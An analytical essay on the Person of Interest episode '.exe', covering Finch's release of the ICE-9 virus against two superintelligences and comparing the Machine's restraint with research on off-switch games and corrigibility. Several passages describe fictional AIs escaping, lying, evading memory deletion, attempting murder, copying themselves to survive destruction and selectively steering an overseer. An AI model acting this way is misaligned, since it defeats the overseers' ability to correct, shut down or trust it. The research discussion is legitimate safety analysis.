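# Person of Interest, ".exe": Finch's decision to destroy both superintelligences

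## The two AIs, the virus and what happens when it is released

".exe" is the next-to-last episode of *Person of Interest*, a science-fiction crime drama created by Jonathan Nolan that ran on the American network CBS from 2011 to 2016. It first aired on 14 June 2016, a week before the series finale, "return 0". In the episode, a programmer releases a computer virus to destroy a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field (the characters say "ASI", for artificial superintelligence). He knows that the virus will also destroy much of the world's computing and a second superintelligence, which he built and which has spent years helping him save lives.

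The programmer is Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he built the Machine for the US government to predict terrorist attacks from electronic communications and surveillance video. The Machine also predicts ordinary murders, which the government considers irrelevant. Finch eventually decides to act on those himself. The Machine gives him only a Social Security number, so he doesn't know whether its owner will be the victim or the killer.

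He hires John Reese, a former soldier and CIA operative, to find these people and step in. Reese blackmails Lionel Fusco, a corrupt New York detective, into joining them, and Fusco becomes honest over the years. Sameen Shaw used to kill terrorism suspects for a government programme without knowing that the Machine had identified them. Root, whose real name is Samantha Groves, is a hacker and contract killer who becomes the one person the Machine talks to directly.

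John Greer, a former British intelligence officer, brought the Machine's rival, Samaritan, into service through his private firm, Decima Technologies, though by ".exe" he insists he does not control it. The Machine hands over a number and lets people work out the rest, whereas Samaritan reshapes society to its own plan and has its agents kill those it judges disruptive. In the fourth season, the two AIs meet through human proxies and argue over whether humanity does better with free will or with firm guidance. They reach no agreement, and both understand when they part that Samaritan will try to destroy the Machine.

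Finch fights this war within limits until two episodes before ".exe", when he visits a café he used to go to with his fiancée, Grace Hendricks, who believes him dead. The visit exposes his false identity, and Samaritan sends many operatives after him. Root and the crime boss Carl Elias both die protecting him. The Machine breaks Finch out of jail and starts speaking to him in Root's voice. The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest says goodbye to the numbers* treats the two deaths as the last straw for a man whose scruples had got his friends killed and left his enemies stronger. Finch more or less agrees, telling the Machine that he has intended nothing but good and that it hasn't got them very far.

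### Building the weapon

Finch goes to get a military computer virus called ICE-9. According to the Person of Interest Wiki's *ICE-9 Virus*, a fan-edited page, the Department of Defense developed it for purposes the series never explains and stored it at Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio, Texas. Finch steals it in "Synecdoche", the episode before ".exe", while Reese, Shaw and Fusco are in Washington stopping an attempt on the President's life. The Machine deals with the base's security force, but one guard, whose daughter is waiting for a heart transplant, catches Finch on the way out. In some summaries, Finch secures the man's silence by promising to help her. According to The A.V. Club, he also makes a threat, saying the girl can go to the top of the transplant list or to the bottom, where she will die within five weeks.

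The virus is named in tribute to Kurt Vonnegut, whose novel *Cat's Cradle* features ice-nine, a form of water that stays solid up to 45.8 °C. Any amount of it turns the ordinary water it touches into more ice-nine, even inside a human body. The name suits a virus that spreads by contact through everything connected. It also hints at the virus's one limit, since ice-nine cannot freeze water it never touches.

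Finch needs a way to spread ICE-9. At the start of ".exe" he is sitting in the house of Richard Barnett, a hacker who once sold Russia's security service a propagation module, the part of a malicious program that copies it from one computer to the next. The Russians used it to plant spyware in American technology firms. Finch adds the module to ICE-9. By the time Barnett comes home, Finch has disabled the alarm and changed the combination on the gun safe. He points out that Barnett would have to explain the Russian sale to the FBI if he called the authorities. Barnett recognises the virus and assumes that Finch means to bring down the internet, but Finch says he has a bigger target.

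He also sets the virus to do nothing, once in place, until it receives a spoken password. The wiki calls this a failsafe and notes that Finch leaves it out when he uses ICE-9 a second time, in "return 0". ICE-9 is the virus, Barnett's module spreads it, and the password starts it. These parts are easy to confuse. In The Workprint's *‘Person of Interest’* (2016), a recapper who had watched every episode wonders whether ICE-9 was the virus or just the password.

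The characters expect the virus to destroy the Machine as well as Samaritan, because both run on the same connected world. Surette writes in *Person of Interest*, his TV Guide recap of the finale, that it should also hit "everything else with an internet connection". *Person Of Interest knows there's only one answer to "what if?"*, The A.V. Club's review, predicts that it will cripple the world in the short term. According to the official synopsis on Apple TV's *Person of Interest* page, the mission may also kill Finch.

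### Inside Fort Meade

Samaritan runs from the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, at Fort Meade in Maryland. TVmaze's *exe Recap* gives the fullest scene-by-scene account of how Finch gets in. The Machine drives him to an airfield in Barnett's car, and he flies out under Barnett's name. Near Washington he picks up Emile Bertrand, a NATO intelligence official, and poses as his driver to pass the outer gate, then shoots him with a tranquilliser dart and takes his identity. At the security check the Machine makes the scanner show a gun in another visitor's bag, and the distracted guard waves Finch on.

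From there Finch is alone, because copper mesh lining the building blocks radio signals and the Machine can no longer speak to him or see what he is doing. He passes a retinal scanner on the second try; the Person of Interest Wiki's *Destruction of Samaritan* explains that the Machine had altered Bertrand's stored scan to match Finch's eye. In the server room he loads ICE-9 past the firewall and onto the NSA's internal network. Before he can speak the password that activates it, a Samaritan agent named Zachary walks in with armed men and gestures to him to keep quiet. TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap* also places the capture just before he speaks the password. The virus therefore remains loaded but inactive in Samaritan's own network for most of the episode.

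Greer receives Finch politely and asks whether the Machine knows that ICE-9 will kill it. Finch supposes that it has worked this out. Greer says Samaritan does not want the Machine dead, because the Machine is the only other one of its kind. Samaritan is building an ark for a coming "Great Filter" (the phrase usually means a barrier that few civilisations survive), and Greer offers the Machine a place aboard as its companion. Greer also shows Finch the good Samaritan has done, and his colleague Travers remarks that they have killed only a small minority of people.

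In New York, Fusco is investigating the deaths of some of that minority. A dozen bodies have turned up in a demolished tunnel in Queens, and the newspapers blame a serial killer. Fusco, who has been tracking these missing people for weeks, learns the truth from Martin LeRoux, an FBI agent who works for Samaritan and put the bodies there. The peace Greer is proud of depends on men like LeRoux disposing of bodies. LeRoux takes Fusco to the river to pass him off as the serial killer's next victim and shoots him in the chest, but Fusco survives because he is wearing a bulletproof vest.

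Finch turns the offer down. He says he can never know whether Samaritan cares about human life, so he will never cede control or let the two systems join. Greer smiles, because this is what he wanted to find out. Finch's voice can start the virus, and the Machine's might too if Finch has told it the password. Killing Finch would therefore keep ICE-9 inert for good only if the Machine doesn't know the password. Greer reasons that a man who will never cede control would never have trusted the Machine with it. The door seals, and Samaritan uses the fire-suppression system to remove the oxygen from the room with both men inside. Greer thinks his own death is worth it to stop the virus.

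Greer's reasoning is sensible, but his conclusion is wrong because he has established only what Finch would tell the Machine, not what the Machine has worked out about Finch. He dies before he can learn this, and the mistake makes no practical difference at that moment because the shielding keeps the Machine out of the building whatever it knows.

Reese and Shaw remove that obstacle without quite understanding what they are doing. The Machine has sent them one of Greer's aliases as a new number, then the coordinates of Fort Meade, then a string of digits that identifies a room and a shelf. They get in through the recycling plant next door, steal uniforms, and find an evidence store. On the shelf is a wireless modem that belonged to Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked the NSA's surveillance secrets in 2013. They plug it into a network line, which gives the Machine access. It flashes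 the door code on Finch's phone, which is lying on a table outside the sealed room. Greer has died inside, but Finch crawls out.

Before Finch uses the password, the Machine tells him that Reese and Shaw are cornered and that he may lose his only chance to release the virus if he helps them. He helps them anyway. The Machine shuts doors behind them and empties the building with a bomb threat. Reese kills Zachary in the fight that follows, and Finch slips away and seals a door between himself and his friends. Throughout the episode, the Machine has been showing him simulations of how each of their lives would have gone had it never existed, and it now shows him the last one.

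In the control room, Samaritan warns Finch that he will be destroying his own creation. Finch replies that the Machine's purpose has always been to protect humanity and that it is doing so now, but he still hesitates. The Machine says it comes down to eight letters and his decision, and Finch learns that it has known the password all along and left it to him to say. The password is "Dashwood", the surname of the sisters in Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, the book Finch used when he proposed to Grace. Church (2016), in *Person of Interest Season 5 Episode 12 Review*, also links the password to the proposal. Finch says the word, Samaritan begins to glitch, and he walks out.

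### What "return 0" shows

ICE-9 does not work instantly. By the second day, according to the Person of Interest Wiki's *Episode 513*, a news anchor is reporting a wrecked economy and riots across the country. Markets plunge and the global banking system goes down, which Shaw calls "cyber Armageddon". The damage shown on screen is milder than these descriptions. The A.V. Club's *The moment that truly matters is Person Of Interest’s last episode* lists looting and economic turmoil but points out that the streets around the main characters look nowhere near collapse. It suggests that this was deliberate, though a television budget would also explain it. The wiki's list of victims includes an unknown number of people harmed by the virus's global effects, so anyone weighing the harm caused by Finch's decision has to guess at the largest part of it.

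Both AIs are failing, and the Machine can no longer tell its memories from the present. Samaritan is still dangerous. Its agents dig up Root's body for her cochlear implant and use the data on it to find the team's base, a disused subway station. Samaritan also keeps a copy of itself on a server in the vault of the Federal Reserve Bank in New York. The server is air-gapped, meaning that it isn't connected to any network, so somebody has to carry the ICE-9 virus in by hand.

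Finch and Reese bluff their way into the bank by claiming that a nuclear bomb is wired to Finch's heartbeat, and they gas the guards. Finch infects the server but is shot in the stomach while doing it. One compressed copy of Samaritan escapes.

The summaries differ on how Samaritan escapes. In TVmaze's *return 0 Recap*, it transmits copies over fibre-optic lines, and Finch intercepts and infects them one by one, but a single copy gets past him to an antenna and from there to a Russian satellite. In Person of Interest Wiki's version, it escapes through Finch's laptop to servers in a Midtown Manhattan building, then goes up from the rooftop antenna. There is some support for the laptop version, because a server with no connections should have no fibre-optic line to escape by, and Finch did have to connect something to it to infect it. The two accounts could also describe halves of one route.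 In both, the copy ends up in orbit, where it can wait until people have cleared ICE-9 from the world's networks and then return.

The sources are also slightly inconsistent about what the team sends after it. TV Insider's *The ‘Person of Interest’ Bosses on the Series Finale’s Farewells* mentions only a plan to take out the satellite, and *Episode 513* describes Reese uploading "the virus" in one paragraph and the Machine in another. TVmaze, Surette and Person of Interest Wiki's page on the destruction of Samaritan all identify it as a copy of the Machine, and the last scene of the series makes no sense otherwise. The Machine had asked Shaw to make this copy of its core code without telling her what it was for.

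The copy has to go up from the same antenna, and Samaritan has already taken over a Navy destroyer to fire a cruise missile at the building, so whoever sends the copy will die there. Finch locks Reese in the vault and goes himself, bleeding, but finds that the Machine has directed him to the wrong roof. Reese is on the right one, across the street, with the real briefcase. He and the Machine had agreed long before that they would keep Finch alive. Reese sends the copy and holds off Samaritan's agents while the Machine guides his aim. The agents shoot him down moments before the missile arrives.

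On the satellite, the Machine's copy attacks Samaritan's and wins. This is the least explained step in the chain. Finch has just reminded the Machine that it never beat Samaritan in trial runs, and it replies only that losing is not an option this time. In an interview excerpt on the Person of Interest Wiki's *Return 0* page, Nolan credits the practice it got from those runs, and says the Machine was bound to win once both AIs were reduced to their barest form.

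A week later, the authorities have contained ICE-9 and most of the country's networks are running again. The government blames China for the attack, calls the missile launch a mistake, and shuts down the programme behind the Machine. Finch survives his wound and goes to find Grace in Italy.

Finch set out to kill both superintelligences, and his virus, ICE-9, does kill the original Machine and the original Samaritan. But the virus alone would have left a copy of Samaritan in orbit that could later return. A copy of the Machine destroys it, then downloads itself into the servers in the empty subway station. It is less certain how much of the old Machine has come back. AfterEllen's *“Person of Interest” recap (5.13)* describes a new Machine with little memory. Nolan, speaking to TV Insider, compared it to an amnesiac who wakes up and finds notes about who it used to be. The notes are a tape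 that the dying Machine recorded for it in Root's voice. After the tape has played, a payphone rings on a Manhattan street, and Shaw picks it up.

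## Finch's responsibility and the arguments for and against the virus

By the time Finch breaks into Fort Meade, he has been making decisions about the Machine for fourteen years, and he regrets several of them. The version that helps him in ".exe" was his 43rd attempt. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, which cites the episode "Prophets", the other 42 tried to escape, to kill Finch or to kill one another. One lied about who had written a new line of its code. Another used the password of Nathan Ingram, Finch's friend and business partner, to get into his laptop and tried to reach the web from there. On New Year's Eve 2001 Finch ran several versions side by side, and they destroyed each other until only one was left. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Harold Finch*, when he refused to let the survivor out, it tried to suffocate him by overheating a server to set off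 the fire-suppression system. Samaritan tries to kill him the same way in ".exe".

The 43rd version learned to care about people, and this worried Finch too. In a flashback to 2006 in "B.S.O.D.", it reminds him of the anniversary of his father's death. He decides that it is becoming too human and writes code to wipe its memory every midnight. Ingram tells him this would be like killing it. In dialogue that Eclipse Magazine quotes, Finch argues that people would be "foolish" to think they could control a supercomputer once it had surpassed them. The Machine works out what he is planning and asks how it will learn from its mistakes, or remember him, in a plea that sunbunny (2016) quotes in a review for the website Doux Reviews. Finch runs the code, regrets it at once and tries too late to undo it. He then leaves the code running for years.

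Finch stops only at the end of the second season, when a computer virus lets him free the Machine. Before restarting it in 2015, he swears not to make the same mistake again. This seems to be the promise he recalls in ".exe" when he says he told the Machine he would never hurt it again. After the restart, the Machine has lost its sense of time, so it relives all 42 shutdowns as if they were happening that day, mistakes Finch's team for a threat and sends an assassin after Reese ("SNAFU").

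Finch sold the Machine to the government in 2009 for one dollar ("Super"). In ".exe", he refers to the sale by telling Barnett that he is a man who sold the world. When he later protests that he never meant anyone to die because of the Machine, Reese asks him what he thinks happened each time it gave the government a terrorist's number.

Ingram's death is the most personal item on the list. He had secretly built a back door to the numbers the government ignored, because he could not accept letting those people die. Finch had told him in 2007 that they built the Machine to save "everyone", not "someone" ("Ghosts"). In September 2010 Finch found the back door and shut it down just as Ingram's number came up, and neither man noticed ("Zero Day"). Two weeks later, as Ingram was about to tell a reporter about the Machine, a car bomb killed him and badly injured Finch ("God Mode"). Finch turned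 the back door on again and learned that the Machine had known Ingram was in danger and classed him as irrelevant.

The last item, from "Death Benefit" (2014), concerns Samaritan. The Machine sends the number of Roger McCourt, a congressman who is steering through the legislation Samaritan needs. Reese realises that the team itself is the danger to McCourt, and that the Machine wants them to kill him. Reese and Shaw are willing, but Finch says that if the Machine is asking for murder, "that's a place I can't go." Reese spares McCourt, who then promises Senator Ross Garrison, Greer's contact in Congress, that he will get the legislation through his committee. Because of this promise, Garrison agrees to give Samaritan a trial run. Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit* states that killing McCourt would have kept Samaritan offline. In the third-season finale, Root also tells the others that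 any chance of stopping Samaritan ended when they let him live.

In that same finale, someone asks Finch whether he was right to build the Machine, and he answers that he doesn't know. sunbunny notes that Finch used to be sure. He still doesn't know in ".exe", and the Machine sets out to settle his doubt.

### Five lives without the Machine

The Machine offers to show Finch the world as it would have been if he had never built it. According to The Workprint, it claims 96.8% certainty. All five simulations are set in the same alternative world. In the table, "HR" is a ring of corrupt New York police officers, and Joss Carter is a detective who helped the team and died in the third season.

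| Whose life | What is better | What is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Finch | Ingram is alive, Finch has no injury, and their company is thriving | He never meets Grace and lives for his work |
| Fusco | Carter is alive, has brought down HR and is now a lieutenant | He is an alcoholic private investigator who escaped prison by informing on HR |
| Shaw | Her former partner, Michael Cole, is alive | She still kills for the government, and shoots an analyst who has discovered mass surveillance |
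| Reese | He saves Jessica, the woman he loved, from her violent husband | She sees the darkness in him and turns him away, and he kills himself |
| Root | She is alive | She works for Greer and Samaritan, and still thinks of people as "bad code" |

In the simulated world without the Machine, Ingram, Carter, Cole, Jessica, Root and a detective named Szymanski are alive, while Reese and the analyst are dead. That is a fairly good outcome for the people shown or named, but, as The A.V. Club points out, the simulations do not cover the strangers whose numbers the team would never have received. Saving those people is most of what the team has done for five seasons, so any verdict on whether the Machine was worth building should depend heavily on them.

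The 96.8% figure is also hard to interpret because nobody in the episode explains whether it applies to each life separately or to the whole picture. If it applies to each life, and the five are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 85%. If it applies to the whole picture, it is extraordinarily high confidence for fourteen years of history.

After four simulations, Finch says the world without the Machine "wasn't definitively better or worse", only different. The Machine asks whether he is sure and shows him a simulation of Root's life. In it, Senator Garrison tells Greer that some of his colleagues think Samaritan has exceeded its mandate. Greer replies that they should do their jobs while they still have them. After Garrison leaves, Greer decides that the senator has outlived his usefulness, and Root offers to deal with it. The Machine then tells Finch that Samaritan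 would have existed whatever he did, but that without the Machine nothing would have opposed it.

Reviewers disagree about how much this last scene was needed. Telltale TV's *Person of Interest Review* (2016) says all five lives show that the world is clearly better with the Machine. sunbunny finds Reese's the most affecting and isn't sure why Root's should be the one that persuades Finch. Mark Oshiro, on his site Mark Watches, thinks Root's removes the ambiguity and changes Finch's question from whether his choices were worth it to whether a world with the Machine is worth having if Samaritan is in it too.

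Root's simulation also changes what the first four mean, because it shows that Samaritan was already running in all of them. Shaw's orders came from it, and the analyst died for finding out about it. So when Finch said "different", he was looking at life under an unopposed Samaritan, and he did not find it clearly worse than his own. This supports Greer's argument, though nobody in the episode points it out.

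### Greer's case and Finch's answer

Greer's first argument is about results. He makes his most specific claims in the last simulation, where he tells Garrison that crime has fallen and that education and employment are up. In Fusco's simulation, too, the police have few new cases apart from missing persons, which have risen. These results come from a simulated world where Samaritan has had longer and met no resistance, so they are a forecast of what it could do in the real one. The Machine, which produced the forecast, had every reason to make Samaritan look bad and still showed it reducing crime.

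Greer's second argument is that only a superintelligence can save the planet or get people to another one. He believes that humanity has yet to pass the "Great Filter", a term the economist Robin Hanson made popular. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, explains the reasoning behind it. Dead matter has to go through a series of steps to become a civilisation that spreads through space. We see no sign that anyone else has completed them, so at least one step must be very hard. Humanity may have been lucky enough to pass it already, but if it lies ahead, we will probably fail at it, as everyone else seems to have done. When Finch replies that humanity has always managed to survive on its own, Greer says it had a little help from the gods.

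The weak point in Greer's argument is his claim that the Filter is "coming". An empty sky is some evidence that a Filter exists, but it doesn't show whether the Filter is in the past or the future, let alone what it is or when to expect it. Greer also needs Samaritan to be the remedy, but a superintelligence that its makers cannot control could just as well destroy them. The argument still has some force, because if there is even a modest chance that he is right, destroying the only two superintelligences in existence could deprive humanity of its future.

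Greer's offer to spare the Machine adds to his case against the virus. Samaritan wants a companion, so accepting would let Finch keep his promise, and a second superintelligence might even restrain the first. Greer also has no obvious selfish motive. He told Finch before Samaritan came online that he did not intend to control it, and he is about to die for it. According to Gizmodo's *The Most Terrible Revelation In Last Night’s Person Of Interest*, Samaritan wants to guide people because it believes they are too greedy, corrupt and destructive to be left alone.

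Greer's best argument is probably his warning that a new superintelligence will eventually arise. Finch thinks Greer has gone mad and doesn't really answer the warning. But the Machine later tells Finch much the same thing about Samaritan, and Ingram had already said in the first simulation that if the government wants such a system, it will get one.

Finch gives two separate replies to the rest. He says humanity can go back to determining its own fate once the virus has destroyed both superintelligences. He also refuses to cede control to something whose concern for human life nobody can verify. The first reply is an objection to being ruled at all, so it would hold even if Samaritan were kind. The second would still matter to someone who was happy to be ruled by a kind machine, because they would have no way to check that the machine was kind.

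The second argument is weaker than it needs to be. Finch could never prove that the Machine cared about people either, but he came to trust it because of how it behaved over many years. Samaritan does badly on the same test. It left a dozen bodies in a tunnel in Queens, so Finch doesn't need to plead ignorance; he has enough evidence to say that Samaritan will kill people whenever it judges them to be in the way.

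### Does the conclusion follow?

The simulations compare a world in which Finch built the Machine with one in which he didn't, but his actual decision is whether to destroy both AIs now. He lives in a world with both AIs, and the simulations show him one with only Samaritan. The virus is supposed to produce a world with neither, which the Machine never shows him.

The simulations are relevant if the Machine is bound to lose its war with Samaritan, because a world with both AIs will then sooner or later become a world with only Samaritan. Root's simulation would then show what happens if Finch does nothing. Bradley Adams's *Person of Interest - .Exe - Review* (2016) recalls that the Machine has run billions of simulated battles against Samaritan and lost them all. I think this reading is the most charitable, but it takes a premise from outside the episode's own argument.

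The claim that Samaritan was inevitable, if true, is mainly a reason to keep the Machine. Greer's determination was one cause, and he is dead, but the virus does not remove the government's appetite for surveillance or the knowledge of how to build such a system. The next superintelligence would have no Machine to oppose it. Finch's own record does not suggest that it would be friendly, since 42 of his 43 attempts turned out dangerous. He learned as he went along, so this is not a fair estimate of anyone else's odds, but it is the only track record available. The personal blog Sotallytobered (2016) reports that the last word on Samaritan's screen is "INEVITABLE", which can be read as a boast or as a warning about successors.

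The claim that Samaritan was inevitable may also be false. In "Death Benefit", Samaritan's future depended on one congressman, McCourt. If killing him would have stopped Samaritan, then it was not inevitable in the real world, even if it was in the Machine's simulation. Samaritan could still have been inevitable if McCourt's death would only have delayed it. But then the virus may also only delay it, with far greater losses.

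All of this evidence comes from the Machine, one of the two AIs at war. Finch can't check its simulations, and it chose which lives to show him and in what order. The Machine is arguing for its own destruction, so a self-serving lie is unlikely, but it could still be mistaken.

Put as a plain inequality, releasing the virus is worth it if:

**chance of success × harm prevented > collateral damage + loss of the Machine**

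Suppose the chance of success is one in ten. The harm Samaritan would otherwise do must then be more than ten times the two costs combined. Here is what Finch has for each term:

- **Chance of success.** When he asks, the Machine tells him only that it's a long shot, but the only one they have. It gives a figure to one decimal place for a world that never existed and none for the plan he is carrying out. Much of the risk also lies in getting into the building, and if guards had stopped Finch at the gate, the world's computers and the Machine would have come to no harm. What belongs in the inequality is the chance that ICE-9, once released, destroys Samaritan completely. Nobody estimates this, and the finale shows that the virus could not have done it alone.
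- **Harm prevented.** Root's simulation gives a picture of this but no quantity. Travers speaks of a small minority of people killed, without saying how many. If a successor is on its way, the term should cover only the harm Samaritan would do before the successor arrives.
- **Collateral damage.** Everyone agrees that it will be severe, and nobody offers a number of deaths or even a length of time.
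- **Loss of the Machine.** The first four simulations come closest to an estimate, and Finch's verdict of "different" would make the loss small. But they leave out the strangers it saves and any help it could give against a successor. They also leave out whatever the Machine's own life is worth, which is what his promise was about.

So the episode doesn't establish that the inequality holds. It may well hold, since permanent rule by an AI that kills dissenters is an enormous harm that could outweigh a bad week or a bad year. But that conclusion depends mostly on the size of one harm, and Greer's Filter argument uses the same reasoning, that a harm can be so large that almost any sacrifice is justified to avoid it.

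### The greater good or self-determination

LaToya Ferguson's A.V. Club review of the episode argues that the destruction is justified because only the greater good matters. The world can go on without the Machine but not with Samaritan, whose benefits are window-dressing. This fits what the Machine tells Finch when he hesitates over his promise, that breaking it will help to fulfil a much larger one. But Ferguson's argument relies on the inequality, and she doesn't fill in the missing terms either. It also leaves Finch close to Greer, who thinks he is serving the greater good too. Ferguson acknowledges this, mentioning that Finch could have noticed himself adopting Greer's habit of letting ends justify means.

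Finch's decision to use the virus is odd given his earlier choices. In 2003 he taught the Machine chess and then told it that people are not pieces to be sacrificed ("If-Then-Else"). He would not kill McCourt to stop Samaritan, yet a year and a half later he accepts harm to an unknown number of strangers for the same purpose. The best defence is an old distinction in ethics between killing someone as a means and causing deaths that one foresees but does not intend. McCourt's death would have been the means of stopping Samaritan, whereas the virus would work just as well if nobody outside Samaritan's network were hurt. This distinction makes Finch more consistent than he looks, though it doesn't reduce the harm.

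Surette thinks the strongest defence of Finch is that humanity should decide how it evolves. Samaritan may keep people safe, but it takes away their ability to make mistakes, learn from them and control their own destiny. This defence is closer to what Finch tells Greer, and it doesn't depend on the missing numbers. If people have a right to run their own affairs, lower crime doesn't entitle Samaritan to take over. Surette accepts that the same principle counts against the Machine, whose life was always going to be limited if the series was to follow it consistently.

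I find Surette's reading the stronger of the two, mainly because it holds despite the gaps in the evidence. But it has the awkward consequence that Finch defends humanity's right to choose by making one of the largest choices in its history without asking anyone who will have to live with the results. He has some excuse, because the public had already learned about the Machine once, when the anti-surveillance group Vigilance exposed the programme in the third season. The government then cut its link to the Machine and later accepted Samaritan in its place.

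## The Machine's restraint compared with research on switching AI off

In the control room at Fort Meade, Finch learns that the Machine has known the password all along. It could have imitated his voice and started ICE-9 itself. On Mark Watches, Oshiro attributes its restraint to respect, since the Machine was fairly sure what Finch would do and still left the decision to him. The comparison with AI research that follows is this report's. Oshiro doesn't draw it, and the research papers don't mention the series.

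The Machine has very little time to show this restraint. It can't use the password until Reese and Shaw have connected it to the building, and even then it lets Finch rescue his friends first. Nobody asks what it would have done if Zachary had killed him. Waiting for Finch puts the plan at risk, and an AI that cared only about destroying Samaritan would have no obvious reason to wait.

### The off-switch game

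*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would have a reason to let a person stop it. In the paper's model, the AI is considering an action whose value to the person is *u*. The AI wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure of *u*. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the person allow or stop it. A rational person allows the action when *u* is positive and stops it when *u* is negative.

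In ".exe", the action would be releasing the virus, and Finch would stop it by keeping quiet. The model is a slightly odd fit because the action also destroys the AI, but the model counts only gains and losses to people. To use invented numbers, suppose releasing the virus has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 20 units of harm.

| What the AI does | Value in general | Value in this example |
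|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | expected value of *u* | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a rational person | expected value of the larger of *u* and 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6 |

Deferring is the best option because the person's choice carries information about *u*. If a coin toss decided instead, deferring would be worth −1, and the AI would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks *u* could be either positive or negative.

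Real people make mistakes. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. In the example above, suppose Finch judges correctly with probability *q*, regardless of whether release would do good or harm. Deferring to him is then worth 14*q* − 8, so the AI should consult him if he is right more than about 57% of the time.

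The result changes once the AI is sure. If it knows that *u* is +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10*q*, or 9 if Finch is right nine times in ten. Asking a perfectly rational Finch would cost nothing, but it would gain nothing either. The paper also gives a formula for the cases in between, where the AI's belief about *u* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

**gain from deferring = σ² × r − |μ| × c**

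Here *r* is the average rate at which the person becomes more willing to allow the action as *u* rises, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the AI's best guess. An AI should defer when it is very unsure and the person is a good judge, but go ahead without asking when it is confident, the stakes look high and the person seems likely to say no.

The Machine seems to be in this last position. It believes the virus is the only chance of stopping Samaritan, and Finch keeps hesitating. An AI in the off-switch game would take his hesitation as evidence that *u* might be lower than it thought. The Machine instead responds with another simulation, as if his doubt were something to clear up.

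The Machine also has little to learn by asking Finch, because it has watched him for years and knows him well enough to predict his decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited by its assumption that the person's choice is the AI's only source of information about *u*. An AI with other sources might disable its off switch, find out what it needs and then decide for itself.

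Uncertainty could still play some part. The Machine might be sure what the virus will do but unsure how much Finch minds breaking his promise never to hurt it again. That would be a reason to ask him, but his feelings about the promise would hardly outweigh the future of humanity, so they couldn't make a clearly good action bad. Oshiro's explanation, that the Machine waits because it thinks the decision belongs to Finch, therefore fits better than the model's.

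Unlike the restraint in the model, the Machine's respect for Finch doesn't weaken as it learns more. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with a person of limited rationality, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that an AI that is too uncertain will defer so often that it is of little use. The Machine's respect for Finch avoids both problems, though the series doesn't explain how he instilled it, and researchers don't know how to do it either.

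### Is the Machine corrigible?

Researchers call what Finch would want here corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI as corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. The paper sets four minimum conditions. The AI must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it, including in any new AI it creates.

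"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) shows how hard it is to design an AI that accepts being switched off. It considers an AI with a shutdown button, which gets one score for doing its normal work and another for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the shutdown score is too low, the AI gains by keeping people away from the button. If the score is too high, the AI gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

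One obvious fix, adjusting the shutdown score so that the AI always expects to do equally well either way, can lead the AI to press its own button. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss in which the AI scores 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, when the AI scores 10, and the adjustment gives it the same 10 when the button is pressed. The AI now expects 10, so it builds the arm. The adjusted AI also won't accept even a slightly lower score to make sure that machines it builds can be shut down. Ten years later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reported that researchers had made little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

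As the coin example shows, an AI that is willing to be destroyed isn't necessarily safe. Soares and colleagues want an AI to have no incentive either to prevent or to cause its own shutdown. The Machine gets no reward for being off, but it has an incentive to cause its shutdown because it wants Samaritan gone and accepts that it will be destroyed too. This gives it a motive to influence the one person who can speak the password.

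The Machine does this through the simulations, and there is a good case for calling them manipulation. Finch couldn't check them, and the Machine, speaking in Root's voice, let him judge four before revealing the most important fact, that Samaritan existed in that world. The timing of Reese's simulation is especially uncomfortable. In TVmaze's account, Finch is deciding whether to rescue Reese when the Machine remarks that Reese has always been on borrowed time. The next scene is the simulated life in which Reese kills himself. Finch could easily take the remark and the simulation together as a reason to leave Reese behind.

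In the Machine's defense, it was open with Finch about what it was doing. It told him that it had shown him the simulations to help with his decision, and he had asked it to go on after the first. Much of what it showed him counted against its own argument, since Ingram and Carter were alive in that world. When he chose to rescue his friends first, it helped him despite the risk to the plan. It also had nothing selfish to gain. Saying nothing would have influenced Finch too, because he would have decided without information that only the Machine had.

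Whether the Machine counts as corrigible depends on how strict the standard is. Soares and colleagues accept that an AI can change the chance of a shutdown without manipulating anyone. For example, if it takes extra care to make a new subsystem correctable, its programmers may reasonably feel less need to turn it off. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without "inappropriately influencing" the overseer, which leaves room for honest advice. The Machine probably meets this looser standard, though only just, because Finch learns about Samaritan before he speaks the password. It fails the stricter standard, which requires that an AI have no incentive to influence the decision at all.

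".exe" is also weak evidence that the Machine accepts being switched off, because in that episode it agrees with Finch. An AI devoted to protecting humanity would accept its own destruction whenever it calculated that this would protect more people, and might resist if it calculated otherwise. A better test is what the Machine does when it thinks Finch is wrong, and his nightly deletion of its memory provides one. In "Zero Day", he discovers that the Machine had been printing out its memories before each deletion and employing people, through a company it ran under a false identity, to type them back in. This is a clear failure of corrigibility, however much one sympathises with the Machine.

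Samaritan shows much less restraint. It pleads and bargains through Greer, tries to suffocate Finch and keeps a copy of itself in a bank vault. Even without a survival instinct, almost any plan it had for humanity would give it a reason to stop Finch, because it couldn't carry out the plan if it were destroyed. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote their co-author Stuart Russell.

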